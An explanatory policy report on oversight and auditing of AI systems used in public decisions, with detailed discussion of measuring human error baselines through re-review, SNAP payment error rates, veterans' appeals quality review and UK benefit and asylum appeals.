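# Oversight and audit of AI systems in public institutions: what can reasonably be required

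## AI in public decisions and what oversight is for

Public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in work that only officials used to do, such as deciding benefit claims, checking tax returns, processing visa applications, policing, and preparing court cases. Oversight means the arrangements that let people find out how such a system handled a case, get a wrong decision changed, and hold somebody responsible for it. Courts, auditors and appeal boards have long existed to deal with officials' mistakes. Software is harder to oversee because one program may handle every case in an agency, and even the people who built it may be unable to follow how it reached a result.

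An *error* is a decision that departs from what the law and the facts required. Whoever judges this can be wrong, so an error rate means little unless readers know who checked the decisions and how.

### What the systems do

The simplest role for AI is sorting. FBI field offices use machine learning to identify which threats need attention first, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Sorting doesn't itself deprive anyone of a right, but a threat ranked near the bottom may go unread for a long time.

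Other systems score. The US Social Security Administration (2024) lists a model that scores new disability claims by how likely they are to succeed. The model draws on the application forms of millions of earlier applicants, and staff give priority to claims where approval is very likely and the medical evidence is easy to get. Scores of risk cause more dispute. The best-known example, by now an old one, is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica audited it in 2016 and reported racial bias, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) recount in *Can AI be Auditable?*

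Nevada has an AI tool for appeals against unemployment benefit decisions, in which a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and then rules. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), says the tool reads the transcript and documents, summarises them and suggests an outcome, while the referee makes the decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* instead reports that the tool drafts the ruling, including the reasons, and the referee signs it. A referee who receives a recommendation still has to write out the reasons for the ruling, while one who receives a finished ruling has to find a reason not to sign it. Drafting can also be fairly harmless. WOWO's *Indiana workforce agency uses AI to simplify government documents* reports that the agency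 uses a tool to rewrite its standard documents in plain language, and that staff check every one before publication.

A clear current case of a system making decisions about people without an official is harder to find. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists a use called "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement". Forescout sells network security products, so the software presumably acts on computers, not veterans, when it acts without waiting for an official. The notorious past case is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automatic calculations to raise debts against welfare recipients.

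### How many there are

The fullest public count of government AI use comes from the United States, where federal agencies must list their uses every year for the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises them. The combined list for 2025, which the office updated in April 2026, has 3,611 uses, and agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. About half of all entries, 1,818, are in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most of the rest are still being developed or bought, and agencies have retired roughly 9% of the total, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

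Each entry on the list counts one use of AI, however many decisions or people it affects. An entry may be a chatbot on trial in a single office or a model that scores disability claims across the country. The list leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most pure research.

Estimates of growth differ. Government Executive reports a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140, so the two seem to start from different versions of the 2024 list. Some of the rise comes only from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting but had not significantly changed its use of AI.

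The high-impact label matters most for oversight and is the least settled. A *high-impact system* is generally one whose output is a main basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on people, though laws draw the line differently. The federal test under the Biden administration covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to systems that are "the principal basis" for it. Brookings could match about 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had dropped 32 from the risky category, including the FBI's threat triage. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis of a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden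 rules, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to answer. She has a point, because an agency could argue that a tool that drafts rulings for a human to sign is never the principal basis of a decision.

Agencies must report several things about deployed high-impact uses, including whether they tested the system beforehand, whether anyone reviewed it independently, whether they monitor it, and whether people can appeal. Most of these are multiple-choice fields in the form that accompanies the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The answers can show that an appeal process exists, but not how many people used it or won. Even so, Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information.

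Anyone can look up the entries in the combined file on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data, or in the list each agency posts on its own website. A change of name may confuse people searching for them. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it did not change which technologies the law covers, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. The page with the Social Security list is already titled *Super intelligence at Social Security*.

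### Three kinds of software

An inspector who wants to know how a system treats people has to start from what kind of software it is.

In a fixed-rule program, people write every rule, such as one that refuses applicants whose savings exceed a certain sum. An inspector can easily check the program by reading the rules, comparing them with the statute, and tracing any single result step by step. The rules can still be wrong, and a wrong rule will be wrong for everyone it applies to.

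Programmers build a trained scoring model by giving a training procedure many past cases with their outcomes. The procedure, rather than a person, sets the model's numerical weights, adjusting them until the scores fit those outcomes as closely as it can. An inspector can read the weights of a small model but learns very little from those of a large one, so the inspector tests it instead by running cases with known results, comparing scores with outcomes for different groups, and changing one fact to see how far the score moves. The past cases need inspection too. If officials used to wrongly refuse people with a certain illness, a model trained on their decisions will learn that such claims tend to fail. Test results also apply only to the version tested, and models can change. The Social Security Administration, for example, routinely refines its disability model as its applicants change.

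A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. It commonly has billions of weights, none of which corresponds to a legal rule, and the same case file may produce different wording, or even a different outcome, on a second run. The model can also write fluent reasons for a result, and inspectors most easily go wrong by mistaking these for a record of how it reached that result. The reasons are just more generated text, and they may sound as good when the result is wrong. The inspector therefore runs the same case several times, checks every law and fact in the draft against its source, and looks for documents that the draft ignored. In testing, Nevada's tool, which is presumably a large language model, sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the appeal documents.

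### Auditability, error correction and accountability

People often use these words as if they meant one thing.

*Auditability* means that an outsider with suitable access can reconstruct what a system did in a case and test how it behaves in general. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is making its workings understandable to people. In their account, a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, provided that the documentation, logs and access needed for an independent examination exist. Audits draw on *decision records*, each of which stores the inputs, model version, output, human action and stated reasons for one case.

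*Error correction* means finding wrong decisions, putting them right for the people they affected, and repairing whatever caused them.

*Accountability* means that an identified person or body must explain a decision, that others can judge them on it, and that they face consequences. Some use the word more broadly. For example, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, puts governance, data, performance and monitoring all under accountability, so the word comes to mean good management in general. The narrow sense is more useful for setting a standard, because one can check whether it holds. Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) draws a related distinction between whether outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and whether they can identify who was responsible for it. It treats both as preconditions of accountability.

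An agency can have any one of the three without the others. In Nevada, for example, a referee signs each ruling made with the appeals tool, and the department wrote in its award entry that referees have "full authority and accountability" for it. Suppose the department kept the signed ruling but threw away the tool's draft, the model version and the list of documents the tool had read. If the referee faced consequences for a bad ruling, there would be accountability. But no auditor could establish whether a mistake originated with the tool or the referee, or whether it had affected other claimants, and the bad rulings would stand.

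Correction alone has more or less happened already. Staff found the wrong citations and missed documents while testing the tool on old appeals, and the department's director, Christopher Sewell, told The Nevada Independent that both problems were fixed. The public has only his word for this. The fixes required no outside access, and no one had to answer for the faulty drafts.

Suppose the department stored a full decision record for every appeal and let a university team test the tool, and the team published an alarming error rate. If no rule required anyone to reopen a case or any official to respond, the tool would be thoroughly auditable, but its errors would remain uncorrected.

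### What makes a demand reasonable

A requirement for an AI system is reasonable if the public body can meet it, the result is worth the cost and delay, and the requirement makes sense compared with the available alternative.

Nobody can at present give a complete causal account of why a large language model wrote a particular sentence, so a law that required one would amount to a ban. Storing the sentence and the documents given to the model, however, is easy. The gaps that Brookings found look more like weak enforcement than an unachievable rule, because an agency ought to know whether it tested a system or offers an appeal. For hard cases, according to the Office of Management and Budget, federal policy lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle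 to critical operations, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

Caputo illustrates the cost and delay of administrative procedure with a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and required processing 700,000 comments. He argues that audits of AI systems could be cheaper than such procedure because one evaluation of a system can serve many decisions. This is plausible, but he offers it as a forecast rather than a measured result.

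Nevada officials expect the state's AI tool for unemployment appeals to produce a ruling in five minutes, and a spokesperson said human review would take another 10 to 30. The old process took anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours, so the review may cancel out the time saved on a simple appeal but adds relatively little to a complicated one. The department's claim that the tool has cut turnaround by up to 75% deserves some suspicion, because it dates from 2025 and the rollout was only just beginning when the Associated Press published *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* in March 2026.

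People most often skip the third condition. The alternative to an imperfect system is whatever would happen without it, which may not be careful work by an official who has enough time. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in UK public services, and several described council staff secretly putting internal case notes into ChatGPT. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that refusing an official tool does not guarantee that humans alone will do the work.

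Others would start from a presumption in favour of human decisions. The *Phase One Report* (2025) of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology and Disability Benefits proposes that Social Security "prioritize human decision making" when it determines disability. Some reasons for doing so are unrelated to accuracy, such as a claimant's interest in being heard by a person. Whether it would reduce errors depends on how often the human decision-makers are wrong.

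In a hypothetical example, a benefit office decides 100,000 claims a year, or 400 on each of 250 working days. Its staff get 10% of cases wrong, which is 10,000 a year or 40 a day. A proposed AI system gets 6% wrong, which is 6,000 a year or 24 a day. The staff's record is the *human baseline*, meaning the measured error and correction record of the people or institution that did the task before, or would do it otherwise.

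A rule that the system must make no errors would keep it out of use and leave the office with its 40 errors a day. A rule that an official must spend 20 minutes re-examining every claim is achievable, but it would take about 133 hours of work a day, or some 18 full-time staff. Even if they caught all 24 daily errors, which is optimistic, each correction would take five and a half hours of work. That could well be justified where a wrong refusal means that a family cannot pay its rent, but hardly where the mistake is a few dollars either way. Keeping a decision record for every claim would take far less work, and without those records nobody could check a year later whether the error rate was still 6%.

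## Measuring human error by re-checking a sample of decisions

In the example above, the benefit office's staff got 10% of cases wrong. A real office would have to estimate its error rate, and it can do so through *re-review*, a second, independent examination of a random sample of decisions. Counting successful appeals can't replace this, because the people who appeal are not representative of everyone who received a decision.

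The idea has a long history in US administrative law. In 1970 the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that officials must offer a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare payments. Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw soon argued that fair hearings would not ensure accurate decisions and that agencies also needed a quality assurance system, which he called the "management side of due process" (recounted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) make a similar argument about the civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They believe judges there decide cases wrongly at an intolerable rate.

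### How re-review works

The agency first draws a random sample of all the decisions it made in a period, both refusals and grants. If the benefit office sampled 1,000 of its 100,000 claims and reviewers found mistakes in 100 of them, it could estimate that 10% of all its decisions were wrong, give or take about two percentage points.

Sampling costs less than reviewing every decision and helps managers tell a one-off slip from a mistake that many officials share. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) also relays Mashaw's point that an agency that reviews every case is under less pressure to fix the cause of errors, because it already corrects each one as it comes up.

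A simple random sample can waste effort on claims that hardly anyone gets wrong. The agency can instead review extra cases of a difficult type, as long as it samples at random within each type and weights each type by its share of all cases when calculating the overall error rate. Singling out particular officials is riskier. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration's Bellmon review targeted the judges most inclined to grant disability benefits, which led to litigation and a political backlash that ended the programme. The review would also have measured error poorly, since judges who grant most claims presumably make few wrong refusals.

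People who had no part in the original decision then decide each sampled case again. Ho, Marcus and Ray want reviewers who know the field, have the respect of the officials they check, and will use their own judgment. These qualities are hard to combine because outsiders are more independent but know less about the work, while insiders may have to review the work of a friend or a boss. Reviewers should ideally reach their own answer before they see the original one, because it is easy to approve a decision that looks reasonable without examining it closely.

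Reviewers also make mistakes, which distort the measured error rate. Suppose the office's staff are wrong on 10% of yes-or-no claims and the reviewers, independently, on 5%. The reviewers will rightly object to 9.5% of all decisions and wrongly object to another 4.5%, so the office will report an error rate of 14%. If a second reviewer re-checks some of the cases, the agency can at least see how often its reviewers disagree.

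The agency also has to define what counts as an error. A reviewer might ask whether she would have reached the same result, whether a reasonable official could have reached it, or whether a court would overturn it. Refusing a borderline back-pain claim may be an error on the first test and acceptable on the second. The official's reasoning matters as well as the result, because an official who misreads a rule but happens to reach the right answer will probably misread it again.

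There is a reasonable argument for looking only for clear mistakes. *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) examined Social Security's hearing office, where reviewers took this approach. An average disability claim was then worth about $30,000, and the agency spent less than $500 deciding it. On those figures, one extra percentage point of accuracy appeared to be worth $300 a claim, enough to justify a 60% rise in administrative spending.

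Mashaw thought this calculation too crude. Disability is a matter of degree, although the decision is yes or no. Refusing benefits to somebody in a coma is a terrible mistake. For a 55-year-old semi-skilled worker with high blood pressure and a bad back, either answer may be defensible, and a wrong one does society much less harm. Mistakes in such cases are also expensive to detect, so reviewers do more good by concentrating on the clear ones. This is a sound argument about where to spend effort, but it does not justify counting only the clear mistakes and calling every other decision accurate.

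The agency should publish its error rate along with the definition of error it used. It also has to act on the reviewers' findings, by correcting the cases, telling the officials, changing the training or imposing a penalty. If reviewers check drafts, officials can correct mistakes before they harm anyone, but every check causes some delay. Checking decisions afterwards causes no delay, but an official who hears about a mistake months later may not remember the case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) concludes that no single design suits every agency.

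### Payment errors in food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households in the United States buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much each household gets, while the federal government has until now paid for the benefits.

Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. State reviewers re-check each household's file, interview the household, verify facts such as wages and rent, and work out what the benefit should have been. Federal reviewers then repeat a random sample of these reviews, and the federal government uses the differences to adjust the state's error rate.

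The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reports a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, above the 6% threshold Congress set. The errors came to $10.1 billion, which implies total benefits of about $95 billion.

The 10.62% rate is a share of benefit money, not the share of decisions that officials got wrong. Suppose a state should pay 100 households $200 each, but it pays five of them $100 too much and another five $100 too little. It spends the correct total of $20,000, but 10% of its cases are wrong. The payment error rate is 5%, because the method adds the overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out. Errors below a small monthly sum, which the department adjusts each year, don't count.

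The rate does not measure fraud either. A caseworker who mistypes a wage and a parent who forgets to report a new job both cause payment errors without cheating anyone. The rate would also miss a household that received the right amount and then illegally sold its benefits for cash. USDA describes the 2025 rate as showing "significant waste", but that term doesn't fit underpayments, where a poor household went without money it was owed.

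The payment error rate also excludes people who wrongly received nothing. States review samples of refusals and terminations separately, and the results go into a different measure. Both measures are needed to judge how well officials decide SNAP claims, because an office could lower its payment error rate by turning away every applicant whose income was hard to verify.

High error rates will cost most states much more from October 1, 2027, when fiscal 2028 begins. Most states with a rate of 6% or more will then have to pay 5% of their residents' benefits, rising to 10% at an error rate of 8% and 15% at 10%. Fiscal 2025 is the first year whose error rate could count. States at or above 6% must also submit a plan to address the causes of their errors, and some may owe a separate penalty.

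A state that pays $2 billion a year in benefits would owe $100 million at an error rate of 7.9% and $200 million at 8.1%. Because the rate is estimated from a sample, chance could easily account for the difference between those two rates.

A state government therefore has a strong incentive to want lenient reviewers, and the first-stage reviewers work for it. The federal re-check makes the figure more credible but doesn't guarantee that it is reliable. The department published no national rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016 because it had found that many states' reviews were unreliable.

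### Accuracy at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the Department of Veterans Affairs, measures its own accuracy. It hears appeals from veterans when the department has refused them disability payments or other benefits. In fiscal 2020 to 2022 it decided around 100,000 appeals a year. Veterans who lose can appeal to a separate court, the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

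GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes how the Board of Veterans' Appeals checks its draft decisions. Each month, staff attorneys use checklists to review about 300 randomly selected drafts. To respect the judges' independence, they look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". Most of the attorneys, and their chief, must agree that something meets the Board's definition of an error before anyone tells the judge. The judge may then correct the draft or leave it unchanged.

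In fiscal 2022 the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they reviewed under the Board's newer appeals procedure. The Board reported an accuracy rate of 91.9%, just under its target of 92%. The 8.1% error rate is not a rate of wrong outcomes, because the errors ranged from mistakes that might make a veteran's dealings with the Board worse to mistakes that changed the outcome.

The court sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed in fiscal 2020 to 2022. This is compatible with the Board's figure because the Board says that veterans leave more than 92% of its decisions unappealed, so the court was returning something like 6% of the total. About three-quarters of the reasons for sending cases back concerned how the Board explained its findings, and the veteran might have lost even with a better explanation. Most returns followed an agreement between the veteran's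 side and the department, which a court clerk approved without a judge's ruling. The Board counts one or two dozen outright reversals a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals.

*7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) offers the Board some independent support, citing research showing that it often reaches the same result again with better-written reasons. Hennings, a former Board judge, is now a partner in a law firm that represents veterans, so he has no obvious interest in playing down the Board's mistakes.

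Officials at the court told GAO that when the department agrees to take a case back, it is generally acknowledging a factual or legal error or a need for more information. The veteran then waits months or years longer for an answer. The Board had not analysed why so many of its decisions came back, and its officials said that reducing the number was not one of their goals.

A fairer test is to follow the decisions in which the Board's own reviewers had found no errors. When veterans appealed those decisions, the court still sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Passing the Board's review was evidently a poor predictor of whether the court would accept a decision.

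That finding comes from *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), which used the Board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases and could also test whether the reviews did any good. For nearly 15 years the Board had randomly picked 5–10% of draft opinions for quality review. When the reviewers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out.

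Drafts were chosen at random for the extra check, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way, on average. Effective review should have led veterans to appeal fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court to set fewer of them aside. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on either, and their estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely.

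The Board's reported accuracy of 91–95% partly explains this result. Its reviewers were objecting to only five to nine drafts in every hundred, so they could not have corrected many cases even if the judges had followed every memo. We can therefore infer little from the result about how a stricter review would do. The comparison would also miss any improvement in the unreviewed cases, which could have occurred if judges took more care with all their drafts because any of them might be picked.

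Ho and colleagues attribute the failure to the programme's design. The unit that was supposed to catch errors also produced the Board's accuracy rate, and each error it recorded lowered that rate. The Board reported the rate to Congress and the public, and such performance measures affect its funding. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames et al., 2020), by the same team, concludes that the Board used the reviews to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames, who had been in charge of the review office, told Stanford News that the Board was wasting talented attorneys on "producing an essentially arbitrary number".

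The Board kept poor records too. When GAO tried to verify the published rates, the Board could not find its original data on cases with errors for fiscal 2019 and 2020. It reconstructed the data from old memos and emails, but the result did not match the rates it had reported. It also gave GAO two versions of its list of individual errors, one with 208 errors for fiscal 2020 and the other with 199, and could not explain the difference. A single official calculated the accuracy rate, with no written procedure and nobody to check the work.

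The Board says it has since fixed some of this, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*, a web page that tracks the audit office's recommendations. The Board reports that more than one official has worked on the rate since January 2024, that its budget office reviews the calculation, and that judges must now answer in writing when reviewers point out an error. It also reports that judges rejected only 0.35% of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024. This may mean that they take the feedback seriously, or that the reviewers raise only points that no judge could dispute. At the end of 2025 GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open. It was waiting for documents to support what the Board had told it about three of them, and the Board rejects the fourth.

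The published results have improved as well. Hennings reports that reviewers found 159 errors in 3,598 decisions in fiscal 2024, so at most 4.4% of the decisions contained an error. The figure for 2022 was 8.1%, but it covers only the newer procedure. The improvement may reflect better judging or more lenient reviewing. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that reviewers under pressure to report good results may relax their standard without any change to the written rules. The court's return rate might help settle the question, but the 80% that Hennings quotes is the old figure for 2020 to 2022. A House bill of December 2025, the *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025*, would require the Board to identify in its annual report what causes delays and returned cases.

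### Giving several officials the same file

Another way to study human error is to give several officials the same case and see how much their answers differ, which doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance.

In 1974 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, gave about 50 federal judges the same 20 files on convicted offenders and asked what sentences they would impose. In an extortion case, their answers ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years with a fine of $65,000. Because the files were identical, the spread can only have come from the judges. They were working from paper files without seeing the defendants, however, and Congress has since introduced sentencing guidelines to narrow such gaps.

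Daniel Ho, who led the veterans study, also ran a trial with the public health department for Seattle and King County. Pairs of food safety inspectors visited premises together, recorded violations separately, and disagreed 60% of the time. An inspector has a long list of possible violations to consider, which leaves far more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no claim does.

Asylum researchers have mostly compared the grant rates of different judges, which is weaker evidence because the judges decided different cases. A Social Security example that Ho, Marcus and Ray mention has the same limitation. One judge granted 89% of disability claims, while another in the same hearing office, serving the same population, granted 19%. The second judge may have received somewhat weaker claims, but chance would rarely produce a 70-point gap between two full caseloads.

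Disagreement between officials sets a lower limit on their error rate. If the law allows only one answer to a yes-or-no claim and two officials disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. So if pairs of officials disagree on 20% of files, their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because officials who misread a rule in the same way will agree.

In Mashaw's borderline cases, the law may allow more than one answer, and disagreement then shows inconsistency but not error. Mashaw thought inconsistency was still harmful, because people lose faith in a system whose results seem to depend on who hears the case. He doubted that re-review could fix it, since reviewers can't reliably identify errors in such cases either.

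One remedy he considered was a grid that combines a claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining capacity for work, and gives a fixed answer for each combination. Decisions would become far more consistent, but the outcome of a claim might then depend on whether the claimant was 44 or 45. Social Security adopted a looser grid, with many ways for officials to depart from it.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals rejects one GAO recommendation, that it study how to evaluate whether its judges decide cases consistently. The Board answered that forcing consistency on independent judges would be improper, and that results should vary with the facts of each case. But studying variation wouldn't force judges to be consistent. Social Security has used charts called heat maps to see whether an error is common among its judges or whether one judge keeps repeating it. It has then given that judge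 direct feedback, which a judge who has misunderstood a precedent would surely want.

### When a human error record can serve as a baseline

Anyone using an error record as a human baseline should first check which decisions could have entered the sample. A sample of payments contains no wrong refusals, and a sample of drafts may contain mistakes that a judge corrected before the decision went out. The record should also give separate rates for wrong grants and wrong refusals. Two offices with the same 10% error rate have very different problems if one mostly overpays people and the other mostly turns away people who qualify.

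The meaning of an accuracy or error rate depends on how error is defined. The Board's 91.9% means that its attorneys found no undebatable error in about 92% of the drafts they read, not that 92% of veterans got the right result. SNAP's rate is a better estimate of what it is meant to measure, because reviewers recalculate the correct benefit, but it can't be compared with a percentage of wrong decisions without going back to the individual cases.

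To be usable, an error rate must also come from reviewers who lose nothing by finding errors, or an outside body must re-check some of their work, as the federal government does with the states. The agency must keep the files and the reviewers' findings so that others can repeat the count. Ideally, someone has also compared the reviews with a separate source of evidence. For example, if a court sends back decisions that passed review as often as decisions that nobody reviewed, the reviewers' standard should be re-examined.

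Many agencies will have no record that meets these conditions, but they can make one. If each file takes 20 minutes, the benefit office could re-review 1,000 claims in about 333 hours, or roughly nine weeks of work for one person. Having a second reviewer repeat 200 of them would add less than two weeks.

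## Measuring human error from appeals and exonerations

An agency that has never re-reviewed a random sample of its decisions can usually still count its appeals. The easiest figure to get is the *reversal rate*, the share of appealed decisions that the appeal body changes. Treating this as the share of all decisions that are wrong can be misleading, as UK disability benefits show.

### From 60% to 3%

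People in the UK who disagree with a benefit decision can appeal to an independent tribunal. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the social security tribunal decided about 20,000 cases at a hearing in April to June 2026, across all benefits, and revised the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of them. The rate was 45% for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and 67% for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability.

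The Department for Work and Pensions decides claims for Personal Independence Payment and tracks what happens to each decision. Its publication *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers 3.6 million initial decisions that officials in England and Wales made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. By March 2026, tribunals had overturned 3% of them at a hearing.

The two figures are compatible because most decisions never reach a tribunal. A claimant must first ask the DWP to look at the decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. Anyone still unhappy can then appeal, and the DWP may concede the appeal before the hearing. Here is what the published percentages imply for 1,000 initial decisions:

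| Stage | Published percentage | Number per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial decisions | 54% are awards | 1,000 (540 awards, 460 refusals) |
| Requests for reconsideration | 20% of decisions | 200 |
| Changes to the award on reconsideration | 16% of completed reconsiderations | about 32 |
| Appeals | 7% of decisions | about 70 |
| Concessions before the hearing | 19% of appeals | about 13 |
| Decisions at a hearing | (worked back from the row below) | about 46 |
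| Wins for the claimant at a hearing | 65% of hearings, 3% of decisions | about 30 |

The remaining 11 or so appeals were withdrawn by the claimant, struck out by the tribunal, or still pending. All these numbers are approximate because the DWP rounds its percentages.

The DWP publishes the same figures for later reviews of people who already receive PIP. Claimants won 80% of the hearings about those reviews, compared with 65% for initial decisions, but tribunals overturned 1% of all review decisions. Reviews therefore look less accurate than initial decisions when judged by the reversal rate at hearings, and more accurate when judged by the share of all decisions overturned. Neither measure settles which kind is more accurate, because 93% of the people reviewed kept an award and so had less reason to challenge the decision.

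### What error rates the figures allow

Tribunals overturned about 30 of the 1,000 decisions. If they were right each time, at least 3% of the decisions were wrong. Adding the 13 concessions and the 32 changes on reconsideration brings the total to 75, or 7.5%. This may be slightly too high, because any claimants who won a small change on reconsideration and a bigger one on appeal would be counted twice.

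Tribunals upheld about 16 of the 1,000 decisions at a hearing, and no independent body confirmed the other 984. These figures alone are therefore consistent with any error rate from 3% to about 98%. Nobody believes the rate is near 98%, but ruling out such high rates requires assumptions about people who never had a hearing.

About 100 of the 1,000 asked for reconsideration, got no change and gave up. If they would have won at a hearing as often as the people who carried on, another 65 decisions were wrong and the error rate is 14%. If one in ten of the 800 unchallenged decisions was also wrong, the rate is 22%. I wouldn't put much weight on either number. People with weak cases are presumably more likely to give up, which would make the estimate of 65 too high, but some people with strong cases are too ill to continue or don't know that they could win.

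Appeal figures omit wrongful awards. Claimants who received too little may appeal, but those who received too much have good reason not to, and the DWP does not appeal against its own awards. An office could avoid nearly all appeals by awarding everyone the maximum. The SNAP payment error rate, by contrast, leaves out wrongful refusals.

The figures for recent decisions are also incomplete. The DWP had 71,000 PIP reconsiderations outstanding in October 2026, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), although that number includes challenges to decisions made without an assessment. The tribunal had 129,000 open social security cases at the end of June, 63% more than a year earlier. Some of those claimants will win, so the share of recent decisions that tribunals overturn will rise.

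### Why appealed decisions are unusual

Claimants who reach a hearing got less than they wanted, asked for reconsideration and then appealed. Only about a third of people appeal after a completed reconsideration. If those with good cases appeal more often, the reversal rate will exceed the error rate among refusals. Claimants with a partial award may hesitate to appeal, because a tribunal can consider issues they didn't raise and could reduce the award.

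The tribunal may also hear things that the official never heard. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2024) breaks down the PIP decisions that tribunals overturned by the main reason the DWP recorded. In the first nine months of 2023, the reason was persuasive spoken evidence in 37% of cases, new documents in 1%, and a different conclusion on substantially the same facts in 56%. In 2015, spoken evidence accounted for 67% and a different conclusion for 13%. The DWP took the reasons from the tribunals' decision notices but recorded only one for each case, so the split is rough.

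If a refusal is reversed on new evidence and the claimant had qualified all along, the refusal was wrong on the facts, even if the official handled the available file properly. This should not count against the official, but it can fairly count against the institution, particularly if someone could have telephoned the claimant and asked for the evidence. In 2019 the DWP started doing roughly that at the reconsideration stage, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December, which suggests that much of the missing evidence could have been obtained by asking.

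The 56% are harder to interpret. Some are probably plain mistakes by officials, and others may resemble Mashaw's borderline cases, in which either answer is defensible.

The reversal rate also depends on how many appeals an agency concedes before a hearing. Suppose 100 people appeal and 70 of them have winning cases. If the agency concedes 37 of the winning cases, claimants will win 33 of the remaining 63 hearings, or 52%. If it concedes only 17, they will win 53 of 83, or 64%, even though the original decisions are the same. The DWP conceded 37% of appeals against initial PIP decisions in 2020–21 and 17% in 2024–25, so its reversal rate could have risen substantially without its officials making worse decisions. An agency could also deliberately lower its reversal rate by conceding every appeal it expected to lose.

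Appeal bodies answer different legal questions. Under the test set out in the Upper Tribunal's *KPZ v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), the tribunal hearing a PIP appeal decides both the facts and the law afresh, based on the claimant's circumstances at the time of the original decision. It may consider later evidence if that evidence relates to the earlier date, so a claimant can rely on a medical report written afterwards but not on a later deterioration. A PIP reversal is therefore fairly good evidence that the original answer was wrong. By contrast, cases are often sent back to the Board of Veterans' Appeals only because of flaws in how the Board explained its decision.

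Tribunals also make mistakes, as KPZ's case shows. The first panel did not consider adjourning so that the claimant could attend, and it made an error on the washing and bathing part of the PIP test. The DWP's representative supported the claimant's appeal. The Upper Tribunal ordered a new hearing in May 2026, 22 months after the DWP refused the claim.

### Asylum appeals

The UK Home Office refused 59% of the asylum claims it decided in 2025, counting dependants, and judges allowed 39.5% of the asylum appeals they decided that year, according to the website Asylum in Europe. The 39.5% is an average of four quarterly percentages, not weighted by the number of appeals decided in each quarter.

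The 39.5% rate cannbe applied to the Home Office's 80,264 refusals in 2025 to estimate how many were wrong, because many people never appeal and the appeals that judges decided in 2025 largely concerned earlier refusals. The average asylum appeal took 72 weeks in April to June 2026.

The mix of nationalities also differs. In 2025 the Home Office decided almost twice as many Sudanese claims as Indian ones, but it refused only 421 Sudanese applicants compared with 4,072 Indians, so nearly ten times as many Indians could appeal. An overall reversal rate therefore gives little weight to nationalities whose claims mostly succeed, even if officials decide many of them.

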